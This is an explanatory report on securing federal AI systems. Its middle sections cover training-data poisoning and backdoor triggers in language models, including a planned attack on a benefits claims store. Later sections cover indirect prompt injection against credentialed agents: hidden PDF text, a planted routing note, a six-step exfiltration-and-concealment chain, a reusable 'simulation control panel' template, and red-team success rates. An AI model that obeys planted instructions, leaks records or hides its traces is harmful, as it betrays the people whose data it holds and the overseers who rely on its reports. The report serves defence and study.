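Suppose there are 300 batches and an intruder changes one digit in batch 40. The hash of that batch changes, and so does every ledger entry from 40 to 300. The intruder can recompute those entries but can't sign the last one. To leave the ledger unchanged, the intruder would have to find a different batch 40 with the same hash. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, that would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

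The signature is necessary because an intruder who can change a file can usually replace a hash stored next to it. The links between entries reveal missing batches, which signing each batch separately would not do. The copy at the other office protects against an intruder who replaces the current data with last month's data and its genuine signature.

Like a plain SI-07 check, the chain can't show that the data was sound at the start, because it only compares the current records with the ones the service signed. The signature proves which service signed them, but a service that is working correctly can still sign a false record.

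The ledger's provenance notes are more useful here, although usually only after someone has discovered the problem. If investigators find that a clinic forged reports for three years, staff can use the notes to identify which batches contained its reports and which models were trained on them. They can then remove those records and retrain. The agency also has to replace the current model, because removing records from the data doesn't change existing weights.

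Agencies have a duty to delete old personal data, and the guidance accepts that some deletion may be necessary. An agency can delete a batch and keep its entry in the append-only ledger, because the entry contains only a hash. This is safe for a whole batch, but a hash of a single Social Security number could reveal the number. A computer can quickly hash all one billion possible nine-digit numbers to find the one that matches.

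### Data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker gets harmful examples into a data set before anyone signs it. The signature can't reveal them because it only shows that the data hasn't changed since signing. Some attacks make the model worse in general, while others plant a backdoor that changes the model's behavior only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

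In 2023, researchers showed that an outsider could cheaply poison training data drawn from the web. Some large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, so everyone who uses them has to download the images again. If a website owner lets a domain name expire, an attacker can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Anyone who later uses the list to train a model will download the attacker's images instead of the ones the list's compiler saw. According to NSA, buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection, COYO-700M.

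The researchers found another weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes a snapshot of its text twice a month at predictable times. An attacker could make a false edit just before the snapshot, and the snapshot would preserve it even if a volunteer corrected the page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

Hashes are a good defense against the expired domains. If the list's compiler publishes a hash of each original image, a downloader can discard any image that doesn't match. For Wikipedia, the guidance suggests taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for someone to review them. None of these measures helps with pages scraped from the open web, because nobody checked an original version. The guidance advises organizations that can't vet such data not to use it.

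The 2023 work showed that poisoning was cheap, but not how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large data sets safer. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025).

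Researchers trained language models from scratch, ranging in size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (learned values). The training sets grew with the models, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into each set. In the main experiment, each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

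About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, while 100 were not. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 for the smallest training set would have needed almost 11,000 for the largest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text. Smaller experiments, including some on fine-tuning, showed the same pattern.

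The result is strong evidence against relying on a data set's size for protection, at least from simple backdoors. Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure. A backdoor that makes a model give subtly wrong advice might need more documents, and later training might remove it. The largest model tested was also small compared with today's leading commercial models.

The finding weakens one piece of advice in the guidance, which came out five months earlier. The guidance suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' largest training set had over 40 times as much text as their smallest, and the backdoor still worked.

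The guidance also offers a rule of thumb for telling poisoning from data drift, the gradual change in real-world data that makes a model less accurate over time. A slow decline in accuracy suggests drift, while a sudden one suggests an attack. An agency can use this rule to spot crude sabotage but not a backdoor, because accuracy doesn't fall until the attacker uses the trigger, and may not fall noticeably even then.

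### From web pages to agency records

Most of the methods that the 2023 researchers found wouldn't work for poisoning the claims store. For example, buying an expired domain doesn't let an attacker change a benefits claim. But members of the public can add records to the store by filing claims, and the experiments suggest that an attacker may not need many records.

If 250 of two million claims were poisoned, or one in 8,000, staff who read 1,000 claims at random would have about an 88% chance of seeing none of the poisoned ones. They would have to read about 24,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and they would still have to recognize it as poisoned.

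Filing 250 claims is much harder than posting 250 web pages, because each claim needs an identity that passes the agency's checks. The attacker also doesn't control the labels, which examiners assign. But an attacker could still file simple, genuine-looking claims that all contain the same odd phrase. Examiners would correctly mark them as routine, and the classifier might learn to associate the phrase with routine claims. A fraudulent claim containing the phrase could then avoid closer review.

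Checking the facts in each record might reveal nothing wrong, so a better defence is to search the training copy for phrases that are rare overall but appear almost entirely under one label. This is a form of anomaly detection, which the guidance recommends before training. Souly and colleagues studied language models, and the number for a classifier could be much lower or higher, so agencies cannot treat 250 as a safety threshold. An insider who can edit the labels would probably need fewer records than an outsider.

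The risk from other federal data sets depends on who can add to them. Public comments on proposed regulations carry a risk similar to that of web text, because people can submit them in bulk with few identity checks. Readings from an agency's own weather instruments are much safer, since an attacker would have to break in, tamper with an instrument or recruit an insider.

An agency that only fine-tunes a ready-made model is still exposed to whatever data the model's developer collected from the web. The benefits agency could vet every claim it uses for fine-tuning and still have a backdoor in the classifier, planted before the agency downloaded it. The guidance advises getting the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this while a backdoor remained undiscovered, and the guidance describes filtering at web scale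 as "a best-effort endeavor".

### Unauthorized combination

The third harm can occur without theft or tampering. Suppose the benefits agency also surveyed claimants about drug use and promised to use their answers only for research. An analyst with access to both the survey and the claims store could match them by Social Security number and find out which claimants use drugs. Encryption and hash checks would not prevent this, because the analyst can already read the records and does not alter them.

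The agency could prevent this by replacing the Social Security numbers with pseudonyms that differ between the data sets:

pseudonym = H(secret key, Social Security number)

Using one secret key for the claims and another for the survey gives the same person two unrelated pseudonyms, which the analyst can't match. A small office that holds both keys can still link the records for an approved project. Without the keys, no one can work out the original numbers by hashing all one billion possibilities.

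Pseudonyms don't stop an analyst from matching records across two data sets if both contain birth dates and ZIP codes. The agency could replace these with age ranges and states, but this would make the data less useful for research. It could also store the data sets in separate areas and require approval before anyone exports records from either one.

The Privacy Act already restricts some combinations of data by requiring a written agreement before agencies run certain computer matches to check people's eligibility for benefits. Training a model on two data sets is a less obvious kind of matching, because it doesn't produce a list of linked people. The model may still learn the links, so an agency has good reason to ask for approval before training.

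### The Genesis Mission platform

Most agencies try to prevent their data from being combined without approval. The Genesis Mission exists to combine it. Under this program, the Department of Energy is bringing together federal scientific data sets so that researchers can train models on them. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created it on 24 November 2025, requires the Secretary of Energy to:

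- operate the platform in line with classification rules, supply chain security and federal cybersecurity standards
- identify the first data sets and models within 120 days, including tracking of their provenance
- plan, in the same period, how to bring in data from other agencies, universities and companies with security measures suited to the risk
- set uniform and stringent rules on access and security for collaborators outside the government
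- vet users to "the highest standards"

The order requires outside collaborators to meet uniform rules, while agencies that contribute data are only to be "encouraged" to adopt suitable security measures. FISMA still binds those agencies, so the difference is smaller than it appears. The order also requires a yearly progress report to the president. The required topics include the platform's capabilities, users and scientific results, but not security.

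The American Science Cloud is the part of the platform for open science. According to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), it links the department's 17 national laboratories and 28 research facilities, which previously required dozens of different login systems. The data mostly stays where it is. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's project description, *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery*, calls it a system that "federates rather than centralizes".

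Under this arrangement, no single repository holds all the data, but the shared login gives anyone who steals an account wider access. The platform's designers address this by tying access to projects. According to the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* instructions, researchers first apply for an account, and staff review the application. The lead scientist of an approved project then decides whether they can join it. Computing time and access to models belong to the project, not the person, which is a practical form of access by purpose.

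ORNL's *Patrick Huck PhD*, a speaker page for the platform's lead architect, describes a zero-trust design, in which the system checks every request, even those from inside the network. People, AI agents and automated jobs each have an identity, so staff can trace an action to whoever or whatever took it. If the design works as described, it would help investigators find out who combined two data sets.

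The plans for sensitive data are less specific. The American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* promised separate areas for data of different sensitivity and said that data providers would control who could use or move their data. For medical records, the team planned to rate each computing resource by the kind of data it could handle. These commitments are sensible, but they predate most of the platform.

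The platform also has a catalogue that gives each data set's location and access method, according to the American Science Cloud's *MAG* product page. As with the image lists from 2023, the data at a listed location can change after someone has checked it. The risk is far lower here because national laboratories don't let their domains expire. A signed hash in each catalogue entry would still be an easy way to make sure that two teams using the same entry train on the same data.

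The Genesis Mission has grown quickly by official counts, but fewer people can use its shared platform. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 20 participating federal agencies, and a first supercomputer, Lux, in operation. GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reported that the first funding round would give 342 organizations access to the platform, but the American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits access to approved teams from the mission's first phase.

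Much of the data isn't ready either. The mission's director, Darío Gil, said in November that preparing existing data sets for AI would still take a huge amount of effort (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The delay has one advantage for security, because staff have to go through each data set anyway and can record its provenance much more easily then than after hundreds of teams have trained models on it. But Gil also said that the mission is short of money, and provenance records would be easy to postpone.

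Auditors have found weaknesses in how the department as a whole manages security. In December 2025 its inspector general warned that it had no department-wide framework for governing AI and cybersecurity, as MeriTalk reported. In an audit released by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2026), the accounting firm KPMG called for better compliance with federal requirements, and managers agreed to make the improvements. Neither finding is about the Genesis platform, but the platform depends on 17 laboratories applying the same rules, and a department without a common framework is likely to struggle to ensure that they do.

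### NIH's rules on genomic data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, has stricter rules for a narrower problem, protecting genetic data from research volunteers. It keeps the data in controlled-access repositories, which scientists can use only for approved projects. Since 25 January 2025, these scientists have also had to meet NIST's SP 800-171, a set of security requirements for sensitive government information on systems outside the federal government, according to the University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025).

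In March 2025, NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* extended the restrictions on this data to generative models trained on it. NIH considers such a model, including its weights, a "data derivative". Scientists may train one if NIH has approved the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who also have approval. They must give up the model when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project and keep using it. They also may not paste the data into public AI tools.

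NIH has in effect decided that restrictions on training data also apply to the weights of models trained on it, a question the federal rating standards do not settle. Its caution is understandable because people can't change a leaked genome as they can a stolen password, and the leak also reveals something about their relatives. The rule is also easy to follow, because nobody has to prove how much a model has memorized.

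The drawback is that NIH treats a model that leaks nothing the same as one that reproduces its training data. A scientist who wants to check a published result may find that the model no longer exists. NIH presents the rule as temporary. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025), NIH asked for ways to limit leaks while still allowing wide use of the technology. The March notice also addresses only generative models, so it is unclear what happens to a classifier that takes in a genome and returns a single risk score.

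In December 2025, NIH proposed a broader policy on which kinds of data need controlled access. The draft list includes precise location data, biometric identifiers, personal health and financial data, and facial images, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance. Institutions would have to protect such data even if they never placed it in a repository.

Rules like these will limit what data the Genesis Mission can pool. NIH's parent department has joined the mission, which now includes biomedical research among its challenges. If a Genesis team trained a generative model on NIH's controlled-access genomic data under the March 2025 terms, the platform could not offer that model to all 369 institutions, because every user would need NIH's approval. The team would also have to delete the model's weights when the project ended.

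## AI assistants and agents that hold agency credentials

Even if an agency decides exactly who may open each data set, it can lose control of the data through an AI assistant, because the assistant uses one person's permissions while reading text that others wrote. When a claimant at the benefits agency uploads a doctor's letter, the assistant may read it while drafting a reply for an examiner. A sentence in the letter could influence what the assistant does with the examiner's access to the claims store.

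Ordinary database software avoids this problem by treating the letter purely as data. But developers of current AI agents generally have to combine trusted instructions with the task's data in a single input, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. The language model then has to infer which parts are instructions, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

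*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) demonstrates the mistake with an algebra quiz. One version of the quiz PDF contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but readable by software. The AI assistants Claude and Codex noticed something odd about the document but still solved the hidden problem.

Following instructions found in data is a serious mistake for an agent that holds credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that let a program into other systems. Reco, a security company, planted a fake routing note in a sales record that an AI customer-service agent would read. The agent was instructed to treat records as data and never to follow instructions inside them, but it followed the note and searched for a different company's deals. The database ran the search because the agent's permissions allowed it, and the written rule did not change those permissions.

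### From a planted document to a leak

Security specialists call this an indirect prompt injection because the attacker's instructions arrive in material the model reads rather than from the person using it. An attack at the benefits agency could have six steps, and the agency has a chance to stop it at each one.

| Step | What happens | A control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | An outsider files a claim with instructions hidden in a supporting document | Discard any text that a human reader could not see |
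| Retrieval | The search software passes the document to the assistant | Index outsiders' uploads separately, and search them only when the task requires it |
| Hijacking | The model treats the planted text as instructions | Filter incoming text, and use a model trained to resist injections |
| Access | The assistant requests other claimants' files | Give it an identity that can open only the current claim |
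| Sending | The assistant puts the data in an email or a web address | Block unapproved destinations, and have an examiner approve messages |
| Concealment | The assistant returns a normal-looking letter | Record every tool call outside the assistant's control |

Some of these controls are easy to get around. Discarding invisible text would have defeated Howard's quiz, but an attacker can also write visible instructions on page 40 of a medical file. An examiner who approves 80 messages a day may stop reading them closely.

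The controls on access and sending have an advantage over the filter because they work the same way whatever the document contains. If the assistant's identity can't read a second claim, no wording in the document will make the claims store return one.

Blocking email alone does not prevent data from leaving. An assistant that can load a web page can put a Social Security number in the address it requests, and the attacker can then read it in the web server's logs. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that through EchoLeak, an officially numbered vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an indirect injection could extract data without the user doing anything.

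### Whose permissions the agent uses

How much a hijacked agent can steal depends largely on the identity it uses to sign in. Suppose an examiner at the benefits agency is allowed to open her office's 6,000 claims and asks the agent to draft a letter about one of them.

The agency could let the agent sign in as the examiner. This is easy to set up, and the agent can never open a file that she can't. But she has far more access than one letter requires. A hijacked agent could search all 6,000 claims, read her email and perhaps change where a claimant's payments go. The log would list these actions under the examiner's name, so investigators would have trouble separating her work from the agent's, and she might have to prove that she was not responsible.

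A shared service account would let the same assistant serve every examiner. The account would need access to any claim an examiner might request, which means all two million. The agency would rely on the assistant's own software to check whether each examiner may see the requested file. If that software had a flaw, or an attacker stole the account's password, the claims store would provide no second barrier. The log would show that the assistant opened a file, but not for whom, unless the developers also recorded the examiner's name.

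The agency could instead give the agent its own narrow, short-lived identity. When the examiner opens a claim and asks for a letter, the sign-in service issues a token that lets the agent read that claim for 15 minutes. The agent may do only what both the examiner and the task allow:

agent's permissions = examiner's permissions ∩ task's permissions

| Identity | Claims a hijacked agent could read | What the log shows |
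|---|---|---|
| The examiner's | 6,000 | The examiner acted, even if the agent did |
| Shared service account | 2 million | The assistant acted, for an unknown person |
| Narrow and short-lived | 1, for 15 minutes | This agent acted for this examiner on this claim |

An agent identity with narrow permissions best fits the least-privilege control, AC-06. Until NIST publishes its planned overlays for agents, agencies have to work out for themselves how the control applies.

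Narrow identities work only if ordinary software sets the limits, based on the claim the examiner has open. If the model can request whatever access it thinks the task requires, an attacker's instructions can make it request more. The sign-in service also becomes a more attractive target, since anyone who takes it over can issue tokens for every claim. Somebody also has to define each task in advance, which is easy for a refusal letter but much harder for a request like "find out why this case is stuck".

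An agency without the resources for all this could let the agent keep using the examiner's identity and tag each of the agent's actions. The log would then distinguish the agent's actions from the examiner's, but the attacker could still reach all 6,000 claims.

### How often attacks succeed

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published tests of an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the models most resistant to hijacking at the time. The tests used AgentDojo, ETH Zurich's set of simulated offices, travel services, chat channels and banks. Each scenario gave the agent a legitimate task and put an attack in the data it had to read. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

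The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and the best one worked 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agency's systems in advance.

CAISI added harmful tasks that AgentDojo lacked, including sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and frequently got the agent to carry them out. It also repeated attacks, because a model may respond differently to the same text each time. For five selected tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

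Later models resist single attempts much better, but repeated attempts still help the attacker in some settings. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures below come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's own February 2026 report.

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
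|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five selected tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, added safeguards | Not given | 57.1% in 200 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The measured rate is 63%. Some scenarios evidently withstand many attempts while others fail quickly. An agency therefore needs results for tasks like its own, since an average could hide a task that always fails.

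Gray Swan also ran a public competition with government institutes and AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) analyzes about 272,000 attack attempts by 464 people on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to hide its traces as well as do harm, because users tend to look only at an agent's final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

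The contestants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take, advantages that real attackers usually lack. But the rates also count beginners' clumsy attempts, which lowers them. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model, Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time. The model's failure rate is therefore 0.5%, 2.5%, 4.7% or 63%, depending on who chose the attacks and how many attempts they had.

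Attacks can also transfer between models. Those that beat Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which tells the model it is inside a simulation with a control panel, succeeded with only small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An agency that buys a weaker model to save money may be open to attacks developed against a stronger one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that resistance did not consistently follow general ability, so a high score on tests of general ability is a poor guide to a model's resistance.

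Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In June, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. More recent figures vary widely:

- In September, ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from a German IT company, gave failure rates on indirect injections of 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.
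- In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross.
- Also in October, *INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on average across a range of models, many of them small or older.
- In November, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reported average success rates of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the much older GPT-4o, and over 83% against three small open-weight models.
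- PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's benchmark based on office work, includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

These tests used different attacks, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. They show that injections still work on current models, though much less often than on older or smaller ones.

Even a low rate can matter at an agency's scale. Suppose the benefits agency's assistant reads 5,000 documents a day and one in 1,000 contains an injection. If the assistant failed as often as GPT-6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests, the expected number of successful attacks would be

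5,000 × 0.001 × 0.0287 ≈ 0.14 a day

or about one a week. The real number could be far lower if attackers are rare, or higher if a skilled one targets this agency.

An attack can also do damage without stealing anything. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, 2% of data-theft attacks worked on Sonnet 5, but falsification attacks worked on GPT-4o every time. At the benefits agency, a falsified letter might state that a clinic had confirmed a disability when it had not. In *INFUSE*, attackers took over Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4% of runs, yet the model's score for completing the user's task fell from 75.0% to 52.6%.

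A test that records no successful attacks does not prove that an agent is safe. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of its coding agent's automatic safety check. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that agent, which succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. His web page led the agent through a series of ordinary-looking steps to run the attacker's file, and it contained no harmful instruction for a filter to find.

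### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by its senior scientist Apostol Vassilev that even better guardrails can't stop every attack, though the theorem is narrower than the announcement.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) is mainly about jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for jailbreaks and prompt injections, but both depend on how a system judges text. Vassilev's proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The proof concerns a "checker", a procedure that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and the checker can verify a proof of it.

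1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt produces a longer one.
2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many computer programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompt *x*, it is therefore true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
3. Suppose the checker could verify that statement for some *x*. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, and then outputs that *x*.
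4. This program consists of a fixed part, *c* bits long, and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For a large enough *n*, *c* + log₂ *n* < *n*. (If *n* is a million, writing it takes only 20 bits.)
5. The program is therefore shorter than *n* bits and outputs *x*, which contradicts the statement that the checker verified. So the checker can't verify any such statement, even though some are true.

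Vassilev proves that for every checker, there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that the checker can never verify. However, that statement is about the length of computer programs, not whether a prompt is harmful.

Vassilev's proof does not establish his conclusion that some harmful prompts will get past any policy, or his statement, quoted in NIST's announcement, that "no finite set of guardrails" is "universally robust". The theorem also applies to a system that refuses every prompt, and such a system would let no attack through. The conclusion is plausible for a system that also has to accept useful requests, because human language is ambiguous and attackers can keep rewording their prompts. The evidence for this argument about language comes from experiments such as Gray Swan's competition.

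A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones could exist in principle. In one of the proof's two cases, the chosen statement is false, so a checker that rejects it has made no mistake. Vassilev's practical point, that there are far too many possible prompts for anyone to test them all, is more persuasive.

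Neither theorem gives a success rate or a method of attack, and both allow for defenses that make attacks very rare or very resource-intensive. Based on these results, NIST advises organizations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

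### Limiting access or filtering text

Vassilev counts access rules and approval procedures as guardrails, alongside text filters, so his conclusion, read broadly, would also apply to the benefits agency's narrow identities. But a filter has to interpret a document's meaning, while the claims store only has to compare the claim number in a request with the one in the agent's token. The software can do this correctly for all two million claim numbers. It may still contain a bug, which the agency can find and fix as it would in any other software.

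The main reason to rely on limited access first is that the agency can test the limit directly, and the limit still holds after an agent is hijacked. Filters tend to become less effective as attackers adapt. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks easily beat defences that had reported attack success rates of zero, and they call for designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering them. Collecting more attacks to train on may not help either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported on research in which such training left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

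The "Agents Rule of Two", a 2025 proposal discussed by the software developer Simon Willison, limits an agent working without supervision to at most two of the following: text from untrusted sources, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change records or send information out. The letter-drafting agent reads claimants' documents and private case files, so under this rule the examiner should send the letters, not the agent.

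Limiting an agent's access this tightly can make it much less useful. An agent that can open only one claim can't notice that 40 claimants share a bank account, or find out how another office handled a similar case. If examiners have to approve every step, they may save no time, and some will paste files into a consumer chatbot instead. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, CAISI has found that concerns about agent security are holding back the use of agents in government.

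The agency can recover some of the lost usefulness by dividing the work between two agents. A fraud agent could search the structured payment records of all two million claims for shared bank accounts, without reading the documents that claimants upload. It would have no connection to the outside and would return a list of claim numbers to an investigator. The letter-drafting agent would read the uploads, but for only one claim at a time. An outsider who hijacked it would not gain the fraud agent's access, as long as neither agent can pass instructions to the other.

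Dividing the work does not help when an agent needs all of its access for one job, such as reading clinics' emails, looking up any patient they mention and replying with details from the file. The agency must then either have a person check each reply or accept the risk that its filters will sometimes fail. Filters are still worth having, since the added safeguards on Opus 4.6 reduced the attack success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. But at that rate, an official should not sign an authorization that relies on a filter alone to protect two million people's records.

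## Binding directives on software flaws and cloud settings

The benefits agency can limit an assistant to one claim at a time only while the software enforcing that limit works. The sign-in service, the claims store and the program that runs the model are ordinary software, and attackers keep finding flaws in such software. CISA sets the deadlines by which civilian agencies must fix known flaws, and some are as short as three days.

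### Directives and memoranda

OMB memoranda, binding operational directives and emergency directives all bind civilian agencies, but they have different uses. The example directives below come from CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Usual purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum | The director of OMB | Set general policy | The May 2026 memorandum on logging |
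| Binding operational directive (BOD) | CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Turn policy into a standing practice | BOD 20-01 (2020), on publishing a policy for outsiders who find flaws |
| Emergency directive (ED) | CISA, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Respond to one serious threat | ED 21-01 (2020), after attackers planted code in SolarWinds Orion, a network management product |

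The division isn't strict. BOD 17-01, for example, ordered agencies to remove the products of a single company, Kaspersky.

CISA can also require every civilian agency to patch a flaw without issuing an emergency directive. It keeps a public list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the KEV list, and a standing directive obliges agencies to fix any flaw CISA adds to it.

### What Executive Order 14409 led to

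Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, gave Homeland Security 30 days to release new directives. It also required CISA to expand services that use AI for defence, and to help agencies, states and organizations such as rural hospitals get access to them. Where appropriate, this includes "covered frontier models", the AI models that the NSA's director judges to have advanced hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

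CISA issued BOD 26-04 on 10 June, eight days after the order. CISA (2026) warned in its announcement that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. Attackers can study a patch to find the faulty code, so an agency that delays installing it is exposed to a flaw that is now public.

The order also gave the Treasury, working with CISA, the NSA and the National Cyber Director, 30 days to form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. AI tools can find flaws in bulk, and several companies may scan the same program and send its maintainers the same report. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and help prioritize patches.

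The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the order's deadline for forming it. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but did not say how many it had received or fixed. It also did not name the open-source partners, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted.

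Industry takes part in Gold Eagle voluntarily, and the program relies on the government's existing legal powers. It can tell the benefits agency's software supplier about a flaw, but CISA still has to issue any order to the agency. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. This more modest benefit seems more likely, because finding flaws faster doesn't give software maintainers more time to fix them.

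### The four questions in BOD 26-04

BOD 26-04 replaced two earlier directives, one from 2019 on systems open to the internet and one from 2021 that created the KEV list. Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reprints CISA's text, under which the deadline for fixing a flaw on a particular machine depends on four yes-or-no questions:

- **Is the machine publicly exposed?** The answer is yes if strangers can reach it over a public network such as the internet, wherever the machine is.
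- **Do attackers already exploit the flaw?** The answer is yes if the flaw is on the KEV list.
- **Can an attacker automate the attack?** The answer is yes if software can reliably do everything from finding targets to breaking in.
- **Does the attack give total control?** The answer is yes if the attacker can make the software do anything or can reliably obtain login credentials. An attack that only crashes the software gives partial control.

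*How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, from CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, also counts an attack as total if it discloses all the information on the system. This matters for a vector index because an attacker may want the documents but not control of the machine.

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw that has a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Each agency has to answer only the question about exposure, because that depends on its own network. If one scanning tool finds that a machine is exposed and another doesn't, the agency must treat it as exposed.

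Exposure can still be hard to judge. A post from runZero, a company that sells network scanning, raises the case of a flaw found in the firewall that protects an internal machine. Outsiders may then be able to reach the machine, even though its place on the network hasn't changed. Tod Beardsley, one of the post's two writers, used to head the CISA section that handles vulnerabilities.

AI systems raise a similar problem. The benefits agency's model server may have no connection to the internet and still read documents that claimants upload. If a malformed image can trigger a flaw in the software that reads it, an outsider can attack the server by filing a claim. The agency would be safer treating the server as exposed, even though a narrow reading of the directive would exclude it because the outsider never connects to it.

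### The deadlines

Four questions with two answers each give 16 combinations. CERT/CC lists them all, and they fit into this table:

| | Not on the KEV list, partial control | Not on the KEV list, total control | On the KEV list, partial control | On the KEV list, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposed nor automatable | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Automatable only | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
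| Exposed only | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Exposed and automatable | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine. "Triage" means the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

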